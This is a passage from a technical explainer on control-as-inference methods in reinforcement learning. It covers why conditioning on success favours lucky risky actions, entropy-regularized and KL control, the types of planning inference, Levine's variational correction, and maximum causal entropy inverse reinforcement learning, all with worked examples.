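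Retraining on the agent's own episodes also removes the confounding, as long as the environment supplies the outcomes. If the new agent gambles 100 times without seeing the coin, about 90 of them will lose, and the records will give the right average. Training a language model on its own unchecked text would instead reinforce the original mistake.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct setting was the same in every game for ten switches and varied for the other five. The model was first trained on records of players who knew the whole code, so it was far too confident that its own attempts would open the lock. Retraining it on those attempts reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because more accurate predictions did not reveal the five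 settings that varied.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers associate the two calculations with rival theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory chooses the one expected to bring about the best outcome. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) use $P(o \mid a)$ for the evidential calculation and $P(o \mid \text{do}(a))$ for the causal one. Their example is a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of infection but doesn't cause it, so evidential theory advises against petting and causal theory allows it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that the evidential calculation needs only associations, which an observer can estimate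 by watching similar agents make the same decision. Success conditioning follows neither theory, because it uses the probability of the action given the outcome. Both theories recommend playing safe in the original running example. They can disagree when the recorded player sees the coin, but an evidential agent that knows it hasn't seen the coin can reason that its choice reveals nothing about how the coin landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar argument, the tickle defense, in which knowing one's own motives removes the misleading evidence. Critics reply that some agents don't know their motives.

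### Telling these errors from luck

The luck check in the previous section compares what followed an action in all episodes with what followed it in the successful ones. It can miss both incoherence and confounding. In the race, each path always leads to the same fork, so the check detects no luck in the choice of path. With the visible coin, every recorded gamble won, so the check detects no luck there either, even though the new agent will lose nine gambles out of ten.

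Each error calls for its own comparison:

| Error | Success rates to compare | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | The action in all episodes and in the selected ones | Original gamble, target of 10 | 10% and 100% |
| Incoherence | The action followed by the old policy and by the new one | Ridge path | 50% and 100% |
| Confounding | The action as recorded and when assigned at random | Gamble with a visible coin | 100% and 10% |

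The designer may be able to test for incoherence without collecting new episodes. If the records include good later choices, the designer can give more weight to episodes where those choices match the new policy. In the race, every recorded runner who took the ridge and then went up succeeded. This reweighting is reliable only if no hidden information influenced the choices.

Testing for confounding usually requires new episodes with randomly assigned actions. The designer should compare only the immediate results of the recorded and new episodes, or let the behaviour policy make the later choices in the new episodes too. Otherwise a change in the later choices could look like confounding. If random actions would be unsafe, the designer can at least find out what the people or programs that chose the recorded actions could see.

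Retraining can also help identify the problem, because it tends to reduce incoherence and confounding but doesn't remove a preference for lucky outcomes. In the original example, an agent conditioned on a return of 10 gambles every time, so the winning episodes it collects for the next round are all gambles.

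## Checking whether inference and optimal control agree

The tests for luck, incoherence and confounding need records or new episodes. A designer who already has a model of the task can often predict from its structure whether inference and optimal control will agree, because exact inference produces the optimal controller in some classes of problem and a risk-seeking policy in others.

The posterior policy is random, so it can't match a policy that always takes the best action. A fairer comparison is with the entropy-regularized problem, in which the agent maximizes its expected return minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy:

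$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] - T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy, summed over the episode. If the behaviour policy is uniform, this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. As the temperature falls to zero, only the expected return remains. In the running example at temperature 1, the best policy for this problem gambles 1.8% of the time and has an average return of 4.93, while the posterior policy gambles 94% of the time.

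### Deterministic dynamics

Exact inference solves the regularized problem for an imaginary agent that can also change the environment's transition probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, so there are no probabilities to change and a real agent can do just as well. *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) states that inference solves the regularized problem for a real agent if the posterior dynamics equal the true ones.

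The mountain race has deterministic dynamics, but its conditioned policy avoided the better path 60% of the time. That policy is the exact solution to the regularized problem at temperature 1. A runner on the ridge must always go up at the fork, which the behaviour policy did only half the time, and the penalty for departing from that policy is log 2, or 0.69. The penalty for a slow finish through the forest is only 0.29, the negative logarithm of 3/4. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first penalty but doesn't change the second, so the ridge becomes the more likely choice below a temperature of about 0.42.

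A simple bound shows how low the temperature has to be. Write $\pi_0(\tau^*)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes the best sequence of actions. The posterior policy scores at least as well on $J_T$ as a policy that always takes that sequence, so

$$\text{best return} - \text{average return} \le T \log\frac{1}{\pi_0(\tau^*)}.$$

For a choice between guaranteed returns of 1 and 5 at temperature 1, the bound on the loss is 0.69 and the actual loss is 0.07. If the behaviour policy produces the best sequence once in a million episodes, a temperature of 0.07 limits the loss to about 1.

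This guarantee does not survive even a little chance, because cooling then draws the posterior policy towards unlikely prizes.

### When the agent can change the odds

Inference and optimal control still agree when transitions are random if the agent really can choose the transition probabilities, as exact inference assumes. In KL control, the agent chooses a probability distribution over next states and is penalized for how much it differs from the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) and *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) show that inference solves this problem exactly.

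Control engineers usually minimize costs, which are negative rewards. Write $c(x)$ for the cost of being in state $x$, $p$ for the passive dynamics, $u$ for the distribution the agent chooses, and $v_t(x)$ for the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. Then

$$v_t(x) = c(x) + \min_u\left\{\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \mathbb{E}_{u}[v_{t+1}(x')]\right\} = c(x) - \log\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\,e^{-v_{t+1}(x')}.$$

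The right-hand side is the optimistic backup from control as inference, with costs in place of rewards. It is correct here because the agent really does improve the odds and really does pay for doing so. Setting $z = e^{-v}$ turns it into a linear equation:

$$z_t(x) = e^{-c(x)}\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\,z_{t+1}(x').$$

Suppose the running example is a lottery that, under the behaviour policy, pays 5 half the time, 10 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. A player who can set any odds, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the original odds, should raise the chance of 10 to 93.7%. The average payout is then 9.68 and the penalty is 2.61, for a net of 7.07. Making the payout of 5 certain would net only 4.31. Aiming for the big prize is therefore right only if the player can change the odds, rather than just decide whether to enter.

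The linear equation is much easier to solve than the usual one because solving it requires no search over actions. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, report a test in which a car must drive from one hill to another. Iterating the linear equation was 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, which are both standard methods. The controllers from all three methods performed equally well.

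Their main restriction is that noise and control must be interchangeable, so the controller must be able to bring about exactly the outcomes that can happen by chance. The running example violates this because a win can happen by chance but no action brings one about. Dvijotham and Todorov also exclude problems that discount later costs, because a discount factor γ would raise $z_{t+1}$ to the power γ, making the equation nonlinear.

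A deterministic task with a random behaviour policy is a special case of KL control, because all the randomness comes from the agent's own choices. Kappen and colleagues give the example of blocks on a ring of locations, where each move takes one block to a neighbouring location. Moves are random under the passive dynamics, and conditioning on the final arrangement produces a plan for moving a tower.

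An exact formula can still be hard to compute. The exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for a problem with only four blocks, six locations and 11 steps. Belief propagation, a common approximation that passes messages between neighbouring variables, often failed to converge on larger rings. A slower approximation found a correct plan in every instance tested.

### The noise condition in continuous control

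Physical controllers seldom choose probabilities directly. A motor pushes, and the environment adds noise. Path-integral control covers the cases where pushing is equivalent to changing the odds. In one dimension, the position changes according to

$$dx = (f(x,t) + u)\,dt + d\xi,$$

where $f$ is the passive drift, $u$ is the push and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance ν per unit of time. The agent pays $\tfrac12 R u^2$ per unit of time for pushing, plus any cost that depends on its position.

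Over a short interval $dt$, the push moves the average next position by $u\,dt$, while the noise has variance $\nu\,dt$. The KL divergence between the pushed and passive distributions is therefore $u^2 dt/(2\nu)$. At temperature λ, this matches the cost of pushing only if

$$\lambda = R\nu.$$

With one push and one source of noise, the condition only fixes the temperature, but with several, the same temperature has to work in every direction. Suppose a boat's motors push forwards and sideways at equal cost, but the wind's variance is twice as high sideways. The two directions then need different temperatures, so the method doesn't apply. The method also fails if the wind can push the boat in a direction that no motor can.

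At a fixed temperature, the condition requires a smaller penalty on control where there is more noise. Dvijotham and Todorov call this feature unusual, and there is no general reason for a real machine to have it.

A push can have the same effect as a change in the odds. Todorov explains that over a very short interval, the noise produces a narrow bell curve around the expected position. Reweighting that curve by a smooth function only shifts its center, as a push does. Reweighting a coin toss, however, changes the probability of heads, which the decision to bet cannot do.

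The right controller can still depend on the noise. In Kappen (2010), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, an agent has to finish at either +1 or −1. With time $\tau$ remaining, the best push is

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu\tau} - x\right).$$

When $\nu\tau$ is above 1, the agent steers towards the middle, because noise could still carry it to either side and an early commitment might be wasted. When $\nu\tau$ is below 1, an agent near the middle starts moving towards the closer target. Delaying the choice minimizes the expected cost, so a controller whose behavior depends on the noise level isn't necessarily counting on lucky noise.

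### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Sensitivity to noise is a useful warning in one standard problem, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the push, the costs are quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian. The best controller multiplies the state by a fixed set of numbers, called gains, to get the push. The equation for the ordinary gains contains no noise term, because noise adds the same expected cost whatever the agent does.

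Exponentiating the cost changes the optimal control. Suppose the next position is $x' = x + u + w$, where the noise $w$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the cost is $\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac12 x'^2$. The controller that minimizes expected cost chooses $u = -x/2$. At temperature 1, an agent that maximizes the average of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ chooses $u = -x/(2+\sigma^2)$, which is a smaller correction. Outcomes in which the noise pushes the position towards zero contribute more to this average, so the agent corrects less and relies more on favorable noise. *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, by Shaiju and Petersen, studies the general form of this exponential problem.

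Todorov's method also uses exponentials, but it infers only the states and has no separate variable for the push. The noise takes the place of control, and the KL divergence penalizes a push $u$ by $\tfrac12 u^2/\sigma^2$. If this is the true penalty, the inferred gains are exactly the ordinary ones. The table shows the fraction of $x$ that each controller corrects.

| Noise variance | Ordinary controller, price $\tfrac12 u^2$ | Exponentiated cost, price $\tfrac12 u^2$ | Ordinary controller and Todorov's method, price $\tfrac12 u^2/\sigma^2$ |
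|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

In the last column, more noise leads to stronger corrections because it makes pushing cheaper. With exponentiated costs, more noise leads to weaker ones.

The link between control and estimation is older than either method. Rudolf Kalman noticed that the equation for the best linear controller has the same form as the equation for the uncertainty in a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements. Todorov argues that Kalman's version of the link depends on special features of the linear problem. Kalman's version pairs the curvature of the controller's cost with the estimator's variance, while the exponential relation between costs and probabilities pairs that curvature with the inverse of the variance.

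Todorov's replacement also works for nonlinear problems. The control problem corresponds to estimating a state that drifts at random, and a state's cost is the negative logarithm of the probability of the measurement given that state. But the noise condition still applies, so only some control problems have a counterpart in estimation. Kalman's version may also generalize, since Kim, Mehta and Meyn extend it to nonlinear measurements in *What is the Lagrangian for Nonlinear Filtering?*

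### Adding rewards by drawing a random end time

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, avoid exponentials by using a mixture of episodes that end at different times. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model draws an end time $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and the episode succeeds with probability equal to the reward at that time. A policy's overall probability of success, or likelihood, is then

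$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The likelihood is the expected discounted return multiplied by a constant, so the policy with the highest likelihood also has the highest expected return, whether or not the dynamics are stochastic. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) describes the same equivalence and extends the method to problems where the agent can't see the whole state.

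They find that policy by searching over policies with expectation-maximization, which repeats an inference step and an update. Conditioning once is not enough. In the running example, with returns divided by 10, safe has a likelihood of 0.5 and gamble 0.1, so the best policy always plays safe. Conditioning once gives a policy that still gambles one time in six, as it did with the faithful label. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku accept the method as exact but classify it as learning, because the search changes the model's parameters.

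The mixture adds probabilities over time and the exponential label multiplies them, so the two can also rank policies differently when the task is to reach a goal and stay there. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of being at the goal at the first step and a 100% chance at the second, while another has a 20% chance at each. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher average (50.5% versus 20%) but the lower product (1% versus 4%).

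Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) analyze this difference in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*. They trained controllers to balance a double pendulum, using either a reward that peaks at the upright position or an ordinary quadratic cost, and tried two training algorithms with each. With the peaked reward, one algorithm produced a controller that consistently kept the pendulum upright. With the quadratic cost, neither algorithm produced a controller that balanced it more than briefly. The pendulum's dynamics were not random, so the experiment compares how easily a controller learns from each objective but does not test the effect of luck.

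### Types of inference and their entropy terms

The software that a designer uses may not compute the posterior policy at all. "Planning as inference" can also mean finding the single most probable trajectory, or the best fixed list of actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku put these calculations into one formula. Each of them looks for a distribution $q$ over trajectories that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] + T\left(\mathbb{E}_q[\log P(x \mid a)] + H(q)\right),$$

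where $R$ is the return, $P(x \mid a)$ is the probability of the states given the actions, and $H$ is an entropy term that measures certain kinds of randomness in $q$. Only $H$ differs between the types. The table gives its contribution at each step, with $x'$ for the next state and $N$ for the number of actions, and the resulting scores in the running example.

| Type of inference | Entropy term per step | Calculation | Score at temperature 1 | Score at very high temperature |
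|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $H(x',a \mid x)$ | Adds over actions and chance | 7.76 | No limit |
| Marginal, uniform prior | $H(x',a \mid x) - \log N$ | Averages over actions and chance | 7.07 | 3 |
| Planning | $H(x' \mid x,a)$ | Best policy, averaging over chance | 7.70 | 5 |
| Marginal MAP | $H(x',a \mid x) - H(a)$ | Best fixed list of actions, averaging over chance | 7.70 | 5 |
| MAP | 0 | Most probable single trajectory | 7.70 | 5 |

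Maximum a posteriori (MAP) means most probable given the evidence. Both marginal versions lead to the posterior policy. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku propose planning inference.

At temperature 1, every type of inference favours the gamble. Planning inference removes the bonus for random actions, but it still averages exponentiated returns over chance outcomes, so it selects the policy with the highest exponential utility. As the temperature rises, planning inference approaches the policy with the highest expected return, whereas the posterior policy moves back towards the behaviour policy, whose return averages 3.

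MAP also gets 5 in the last column, but only because its penalty for improbable outcomes grows with the temperature. At a high enough temperature, it chooses whichever action has a certain outcome. If the safe action returned 0.5, MAP would still choose it over a gamble with an average return of 1.

Comparing the entropy terms gives an ordering of the best scores:

$$\left.\begin{matrix}\text{MAP}\\ \text{Marginal, uniform prior}\end{matrix}\right\} \le \text{Marginal MAP} \le \text{Planning} \le \text{Marginal}.$$

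When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same score, and the marginal score with a uniform prior is no higher. This explains why researchers could use several types of inference for planning without noticing a difference.

Among the established types of inference, marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound to planning inference, but it can't plan for actions that depend on the state the agent reaches. Its entropy term equals the planning term minus the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. The best solution under this penalty is a list of actions fixed in advance. If an agent will see a coin land and must then name the side, planning inference gives a success rate of 100%, while marginal MAP gives 50%.

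Replanning after every step doesn't fully solve this. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku tested an agent that had to be at a goal location on the last step. At the start, it could jump anywhere with certainty, but the right jump depended on where it was. It could also turn down a control until every jump led to the goal, but this cut the reward from 1 to 0.33. An agent using a form of marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the control down, because it couldn't count on choosing the right jump later. An agent using planning inference left the control alone and earned the full reward. Perfect MAP inference would average a reward of about 0.13.

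For larger problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku developed value belief propagation, an approximate form of planning inference. They tested it on 5,000 small synthetic problems with varying amounts of randomness. It chose better actions than exact versions of the established types of inference when the dynamics were highly random. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better, because approximation error then mattered more than the type of inference.

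Each of these problems ended with a reward of 1 or 0. The average exponential of such a reward increases linearly with the success rate, so changing the temperature can't make a less reliable policy score higher than a more reliable one. The results show the value of planning to react, but they don't test whether a method favors large, unlikely rewards.

The other test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each and 40 steps per episode. The experimenters set the method close to the limit where it maximizes expected return. Four domains were almost deterministic, and value belief propagation was competitive with the best alternatives. It clearly beat the leading marginal MAP method in the two noisier domains, *Game of Life* and *SysAdmin*, though both were less random than the synthetic problems where its advantage was greatest.

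### Changing the problem to suit the inference

Arriojas and colleagues keep exact inference and change the problem it works on. They make good outcomes less likely in the model, by just enough that conditioning on optimality restores the true odds. If $V$ is the value of each state in the modified problem, the modified dynamics and reward are

$$p_b(s' \mid s,a) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/T}, \qquad r_b(s,a) = r(s,a) + T\,\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p_b(\cdot \mid s,a)\right).$$

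In the running example at temperature 1, the modified gamble wins about once in 198,000 tries, and taking it earns an extra reward of 0.895. Conditioning raises the probability of a win back to exactly 0.1. The optimistic backup adds 0.105 to the extra reward, so the modified gamble's value is 1, the true average of the original gamble. The agent then gambles 1.8% of the time, which is the optimal rate for the entropy-regularized problem.

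The modified problem depends on the values $V$, which are part of the solution, so Arriojas and colleagues alternate between solving the problem and updating the modifications. This method worked on mazes with wind and traps, and on simplified versions of standard control tasks, but they have no proof that it always converges. All the tests used tables of states, not neural networks.

The procedure can also aim for dynamics other than the original ones. In one maze, the agent lost the ability to walk upwards, and the method found a new policy that used the wind instead. But for a small problem, a designer who can compute the values could just average them over the possible random outcomes in the usual way. The modified problem is mainly useful to someone who wants to keep an existing inference program.

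### A checklist for a given problem

1. **Does each action have only one possible next state?** Inference then solves the entropy-regularized problem exactly. Lower the temperature until the bound on the lost return is acceptable.
2. **Can the agent change the odds themselves, and does it pay a KL cost for doing so?** The optimistic backup is then correct. For a physical controller, check that one temperature satisfies the noise condition in every direction.
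3. **Are the dynamics linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian?** Use the ordinary gains. Recompute the controller with more noise and the same costs, and if the gains change, the method is exponentiating the cost.
4. **Can each reward serve as a probability of success?** Choose the policy with the highest likelihood under the mixture of end times, and don't stop after one round of conditioning.
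5. **Does the agent face chance events that it can observe but not control?** Avoid MAP and marginal MAP if later actions should depend on those events. Use planning inference in its high-temperature limit, or a method that keeps the dynamics fixed.

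## Correcting the inference by holding the environment fixed

The posterior policy seeks risk because conditioning on optimality changes the environment's odds as well as the agent's actions. A real agent can change only its policy, so Levine keeps the environment's true odds and finds the policy that comes closest to producing the posterior distribution. The corrected policy ranks actions by their average value over chance outcomes, although it still chooses partly at random.

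### Why the dynamics cancel

Variational inference approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Researchers call it structured when the family keeps some of the links between variables, which here are the links from each state and action to the next state. Levine's family contains every distribution over trajectories of the form

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t),$$

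where $p$ is fixed at the true probabilities and the policy $\pi$ is free. The target is the distribution given optimality. At temperature 1, this is

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}) = \frac{1}{p(\mathcal{O})}\,p(s_1)\prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

The constant $p(\mathcal{O})$ is the evidence, the overall probability under the behaviour policy that every optimality variable is "yes". The KL divergence of $q$ from the target is the average, over episodes drawn from $q$, of $\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O})$. Both logarithms contain the same terms for the starting state and for each transition, so those terms cancel:

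$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{O})) = \log p(\mathcal{O}) - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]}_{J_1(\pi)}.$$

The evidence doesn't depend on the new policy, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing $J_1$, the objective of the entropy-regularized problem at temperature 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so $J_1$ can't exceed the log evidence. In a deterministic environment the posterior already belongs to the family, so the restriction has no effect.

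Holding the dynamics fixed does not correct the inference if the designer minimizes the divergence in the other direction, $\text{KL}(p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{O}) \,\|\, q)$. This divergence averages over episodes from the posterior, including lucky ones, so the policy that minimizes it is the one that best predicts the actions in those episodes, which is again the posterior policy. Training a model on successful episodes minimizes this divergence. In the running example, the resulting policy gambles 94% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the policy that minimizes $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{O}))$.

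### The soft Bellman equation

Levine finds the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, the best policy weights each action by the exponential of its reward. The value of this choice then becomes part of the payoff for the step before. Repeating the argument gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)),$$

and the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. Here $Q$ and $V$ are soft values, not the success rates from earlier.

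This is the soft Bellman equation. It has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming, but takes a smoothed maximum of $Q$ instead of the highest $Q$. Unlike the optimistic backup, which exponentiated the values of the next states before averaging them, it averages those values directly and uses exponentials only for the agent's own choices.

In the running example, the gamble now scores its true average of 1 and the safe option scores 5, so the corrected policy gambles only 1.8% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the rate further, to 0.03%, as a designer would expect.

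The cancellation lets an agent improve the policy without knowing the transition probabilities. Levine derives a rule that runs the current policy, subtracts the logarithm of each action's probability from its reward, and makes actions more likely if the adjusted rewards that follow are high. The sampled episodes reflect the environment's true probabilities, provided that the designer keeps the unlucky ones.

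The family can have other restrictions too. Levine mentions policies that a particular neural network can represent, and policies that receive only part of the state as input.

### How much optimism the correction removes

In the running example, the log evidence is $\log(0.5\,e^{7.70} + 0.5\,e^5) = 7.07$. It is positive because the rewards are positive, so the "evidence" is an unnormalized weight, not a probability. Subtracting 10 from every payoff would lower every score in the table below by 10 without changing the differences between them. The table compares four policies by their score on $J_1$, the average return minus the KL penalty.

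| Policy | Probability of gambling | Average return | KL penalty | Score | Shortfall from 7.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| Posterior policy | 94% | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 6.28 |
| Always safe | 0% | 5.00 | 0.69 | 4.31 | 2.76 |
| Corrected policy | 1.8% | 4.93 | 0.60 | 4.33 | 2.74 |

Even the best policy falls 2.74 nats short of the log evidence (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). No real policy can close this gap, because most of the evidence comes from winning gambles and the agent can't make wins more likely. If the gamble were replaced with a guaranteed reward of 1, the log evidence would be 4.33 and the gap would disappear.

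The gap measures all the optimism in the evidence, including optimism that doesn't affect the policy. Suppose every player also received a free lottery ticket, whatever they chose. The gap would widen because exact inference would overestimate the ticket's value, but neither the posterior policy nor the corrected policy would change. A designer should therefore compare the policies themselves before concluding that exact inference has produced a bad one.

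### When the correction makes things worse

The correction suits rewards that are amounts, such as money, when the designer wants to raise their average. It can backfire when success is a real event that the designer wants to happen as often as possible.

Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, apply the same restriction to reaching a goal. In their simplest case, the agent must arrive at a goal state $g$ at a set time. The reward is then the logarithm of the probability that the last action leads to the goal, and the objective is

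$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log p(g \mid s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t'} \text{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t'}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_{t'}))\right].$$

This means the designer doesn't have to invent a reward, and it gives the agent some guidance before it has ever reached the goal. The full method also infers when the agent will arrive. It learned faster than the alternatives on a range of simulated robot tasks.

However, a route with a higher average logarithm can have a lower success rate. Suppose one route always leads to a place where the last move succeeds 40% of the time. Another leads, with equal probability, to a place where the last move succeeds 99% of the time or to one where it succeeds 1% of the time. The second route is better because it succeeds 50% of the time overall. But its average logarithm is −2.31, compared with −0.92 for the first, because the logarithm of 1% is very low.

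If the behaviour policy takes each route half the time, it succeeds 45% of the time. Exact conditioning takes the better route 56% of the time and raises the success rate to 46%, as Russo's guarantee requires. The corrected policy takes the better route only 20% of the time and succeeds 42% of the time, less often than before training. Here the logarithm makes the policy averse to risk, which a plain average over chance would not do. A designer who wants a real event to happen more often should therefore condition on it exactly.

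### Maximum causal entropy

The soft Bellman equation also arises in predicting what people will do. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from averages measured in recorded behaviour, such as how far drivers travel on motorways. Many policies would match those averages. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller chooses the one that assumes nothing beyond the data. In a random environment, that choice depends on whether the modeller counts only the randomness in people's actions or also the randomness in the environment.

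Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a whole trajectory into two parts. Leaving out discounting and the fixed starting state, the split is

$$H(\text{trajectory}) = \underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

The agent can raise the first part by seeking out unpredictable situations. Suppose every payoff is zero and the gamble is a fair coin. The three possible episodes are safe, heads and tails. Trajectory entropy is highest when all three are equally likely, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble two thirds of the time. If the gamble were a draw from 1,000 equally likely tickets, the model would predict gambling 1,000 times out of 1,001. Causal entropy, by contrast, is highest when the agent picks each action half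 the time, however many tickets there are.

This attraction to noise is separate from the posterior policy's reliance on luck and, in the running example, far weaker. The gamble's coin has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the odds stay fixed, adding that to the gamble's average payoff raises the probability of gambling from 1.8% to 2.5%. Letting the odds change accounts for the jump to 94%.

Causal entropy conditions each action only on what had happened by the time the agent took it. If we conditioned the actions on all the states, including later ones, their entropy in the running example would be zero even for someone who chooses at random, because the final payment reveals the choice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same causal conditioning in a model of very large populations of interacting agents.

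Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among policies that match the measured averages, the one with the highest causal entropy satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The rewards in that equation are weights on the measured quantities, chosen so that the averages match. The policy also has a worst-case guarantee as a predictor. If a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurs, forecasting with this policy minimizes the largest average penalty over all behaviour that fits the measured averages.

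An earlier method, from 2008, handled random environments by summing exponentiated rewards over all possible futures, as exact inference does. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the 2008 method lacks this guarantee. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010), a doctoral thesis, applied the newer principle to more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys, weeks of recorded indoor walking, and games with several players.

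### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works out what someone wants from what they do. Gleave and Toyer describe the standard procedure that uses causal entropy. The program guesses the reward weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, and compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations. It then raises the weight on anything the demonstrator did more often than the model, and repeats the process. Because the soft policy gives every action some probability, the program can treat an occasional bad choice as a mistake without rejecting the reward it had guessed.

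In a deterministic environment, the procedure is simpler because the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. Multiplying this formula by the transition probabilities does not correctly extend it to a random environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that doing so models a demonstrator who can bring about an unlikely outcome at a "log cost", the negative logarithm of its probability.

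An example simplified from Ziebart's thesis has a slow, certain path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5. In the faulty model, the agent can make the good outcome certain for a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, so the −100 hardly matters. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

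The same mistake distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose an observer watches a player choose between a guaranteed payment worth 5 and a one-in-ten chance of an unknown prize, and the player picks each half the time. With causal entropy, the two options must have equal average rewards, so the prize is worth 50. Under the faulty model, $0.1e^R + 0.9 = e^5$, which gives a prize worth only about 7.3. An agent trained to maximize expected return with that figure would value the gamble at about 0.73 and never take it, even though the player took it half the time.

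The value a player places on a rare disaster is even harder to infer. Suppose the player can take a certain 5 or a gamble that pays 6 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes some harm, and the player gambles only 10% of the time. With causal entropy, the observer infers that the harm is worth about −26. Under the faulty model, the player would gamble 71% of the time even if the harm were infinitely bad. No value of the harm fits the cautious behaviour, so the observer can't learn how much the player wants to avoid it.

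Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five clumsy attempts to hover. They inferred a cost function from the attempts and then computed the best controller for it. This controller did better than the demonstrations when measured by the true cost. A rival method did badly because it looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal, and none existed. The test shows how well the causal method handles a demonstrator's mistakes. The rival did not use trajectory entropy, so the comparison can't show how much the causal part contributed.

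Methods designed for larger tasks can reintroduce the faulty model. According to Gleave and Toyer, guided cost learning, which estimates rewards in large tasks without a model of the environment, is well founded only for deterministic dynamics. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, can start from causal entropy, but many of its main theorems also assume determinism. Anyone who uses these methods on human choices under risk should check whether their results depend on that assumption.

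### What the correction leaves in place

The corrected policy still doesn't maximize expected return, because its objective also penalizes departures from the behaviour policy. This penalty can reverse a choice even when outcomes are deterministic, as it did in the mountain race.

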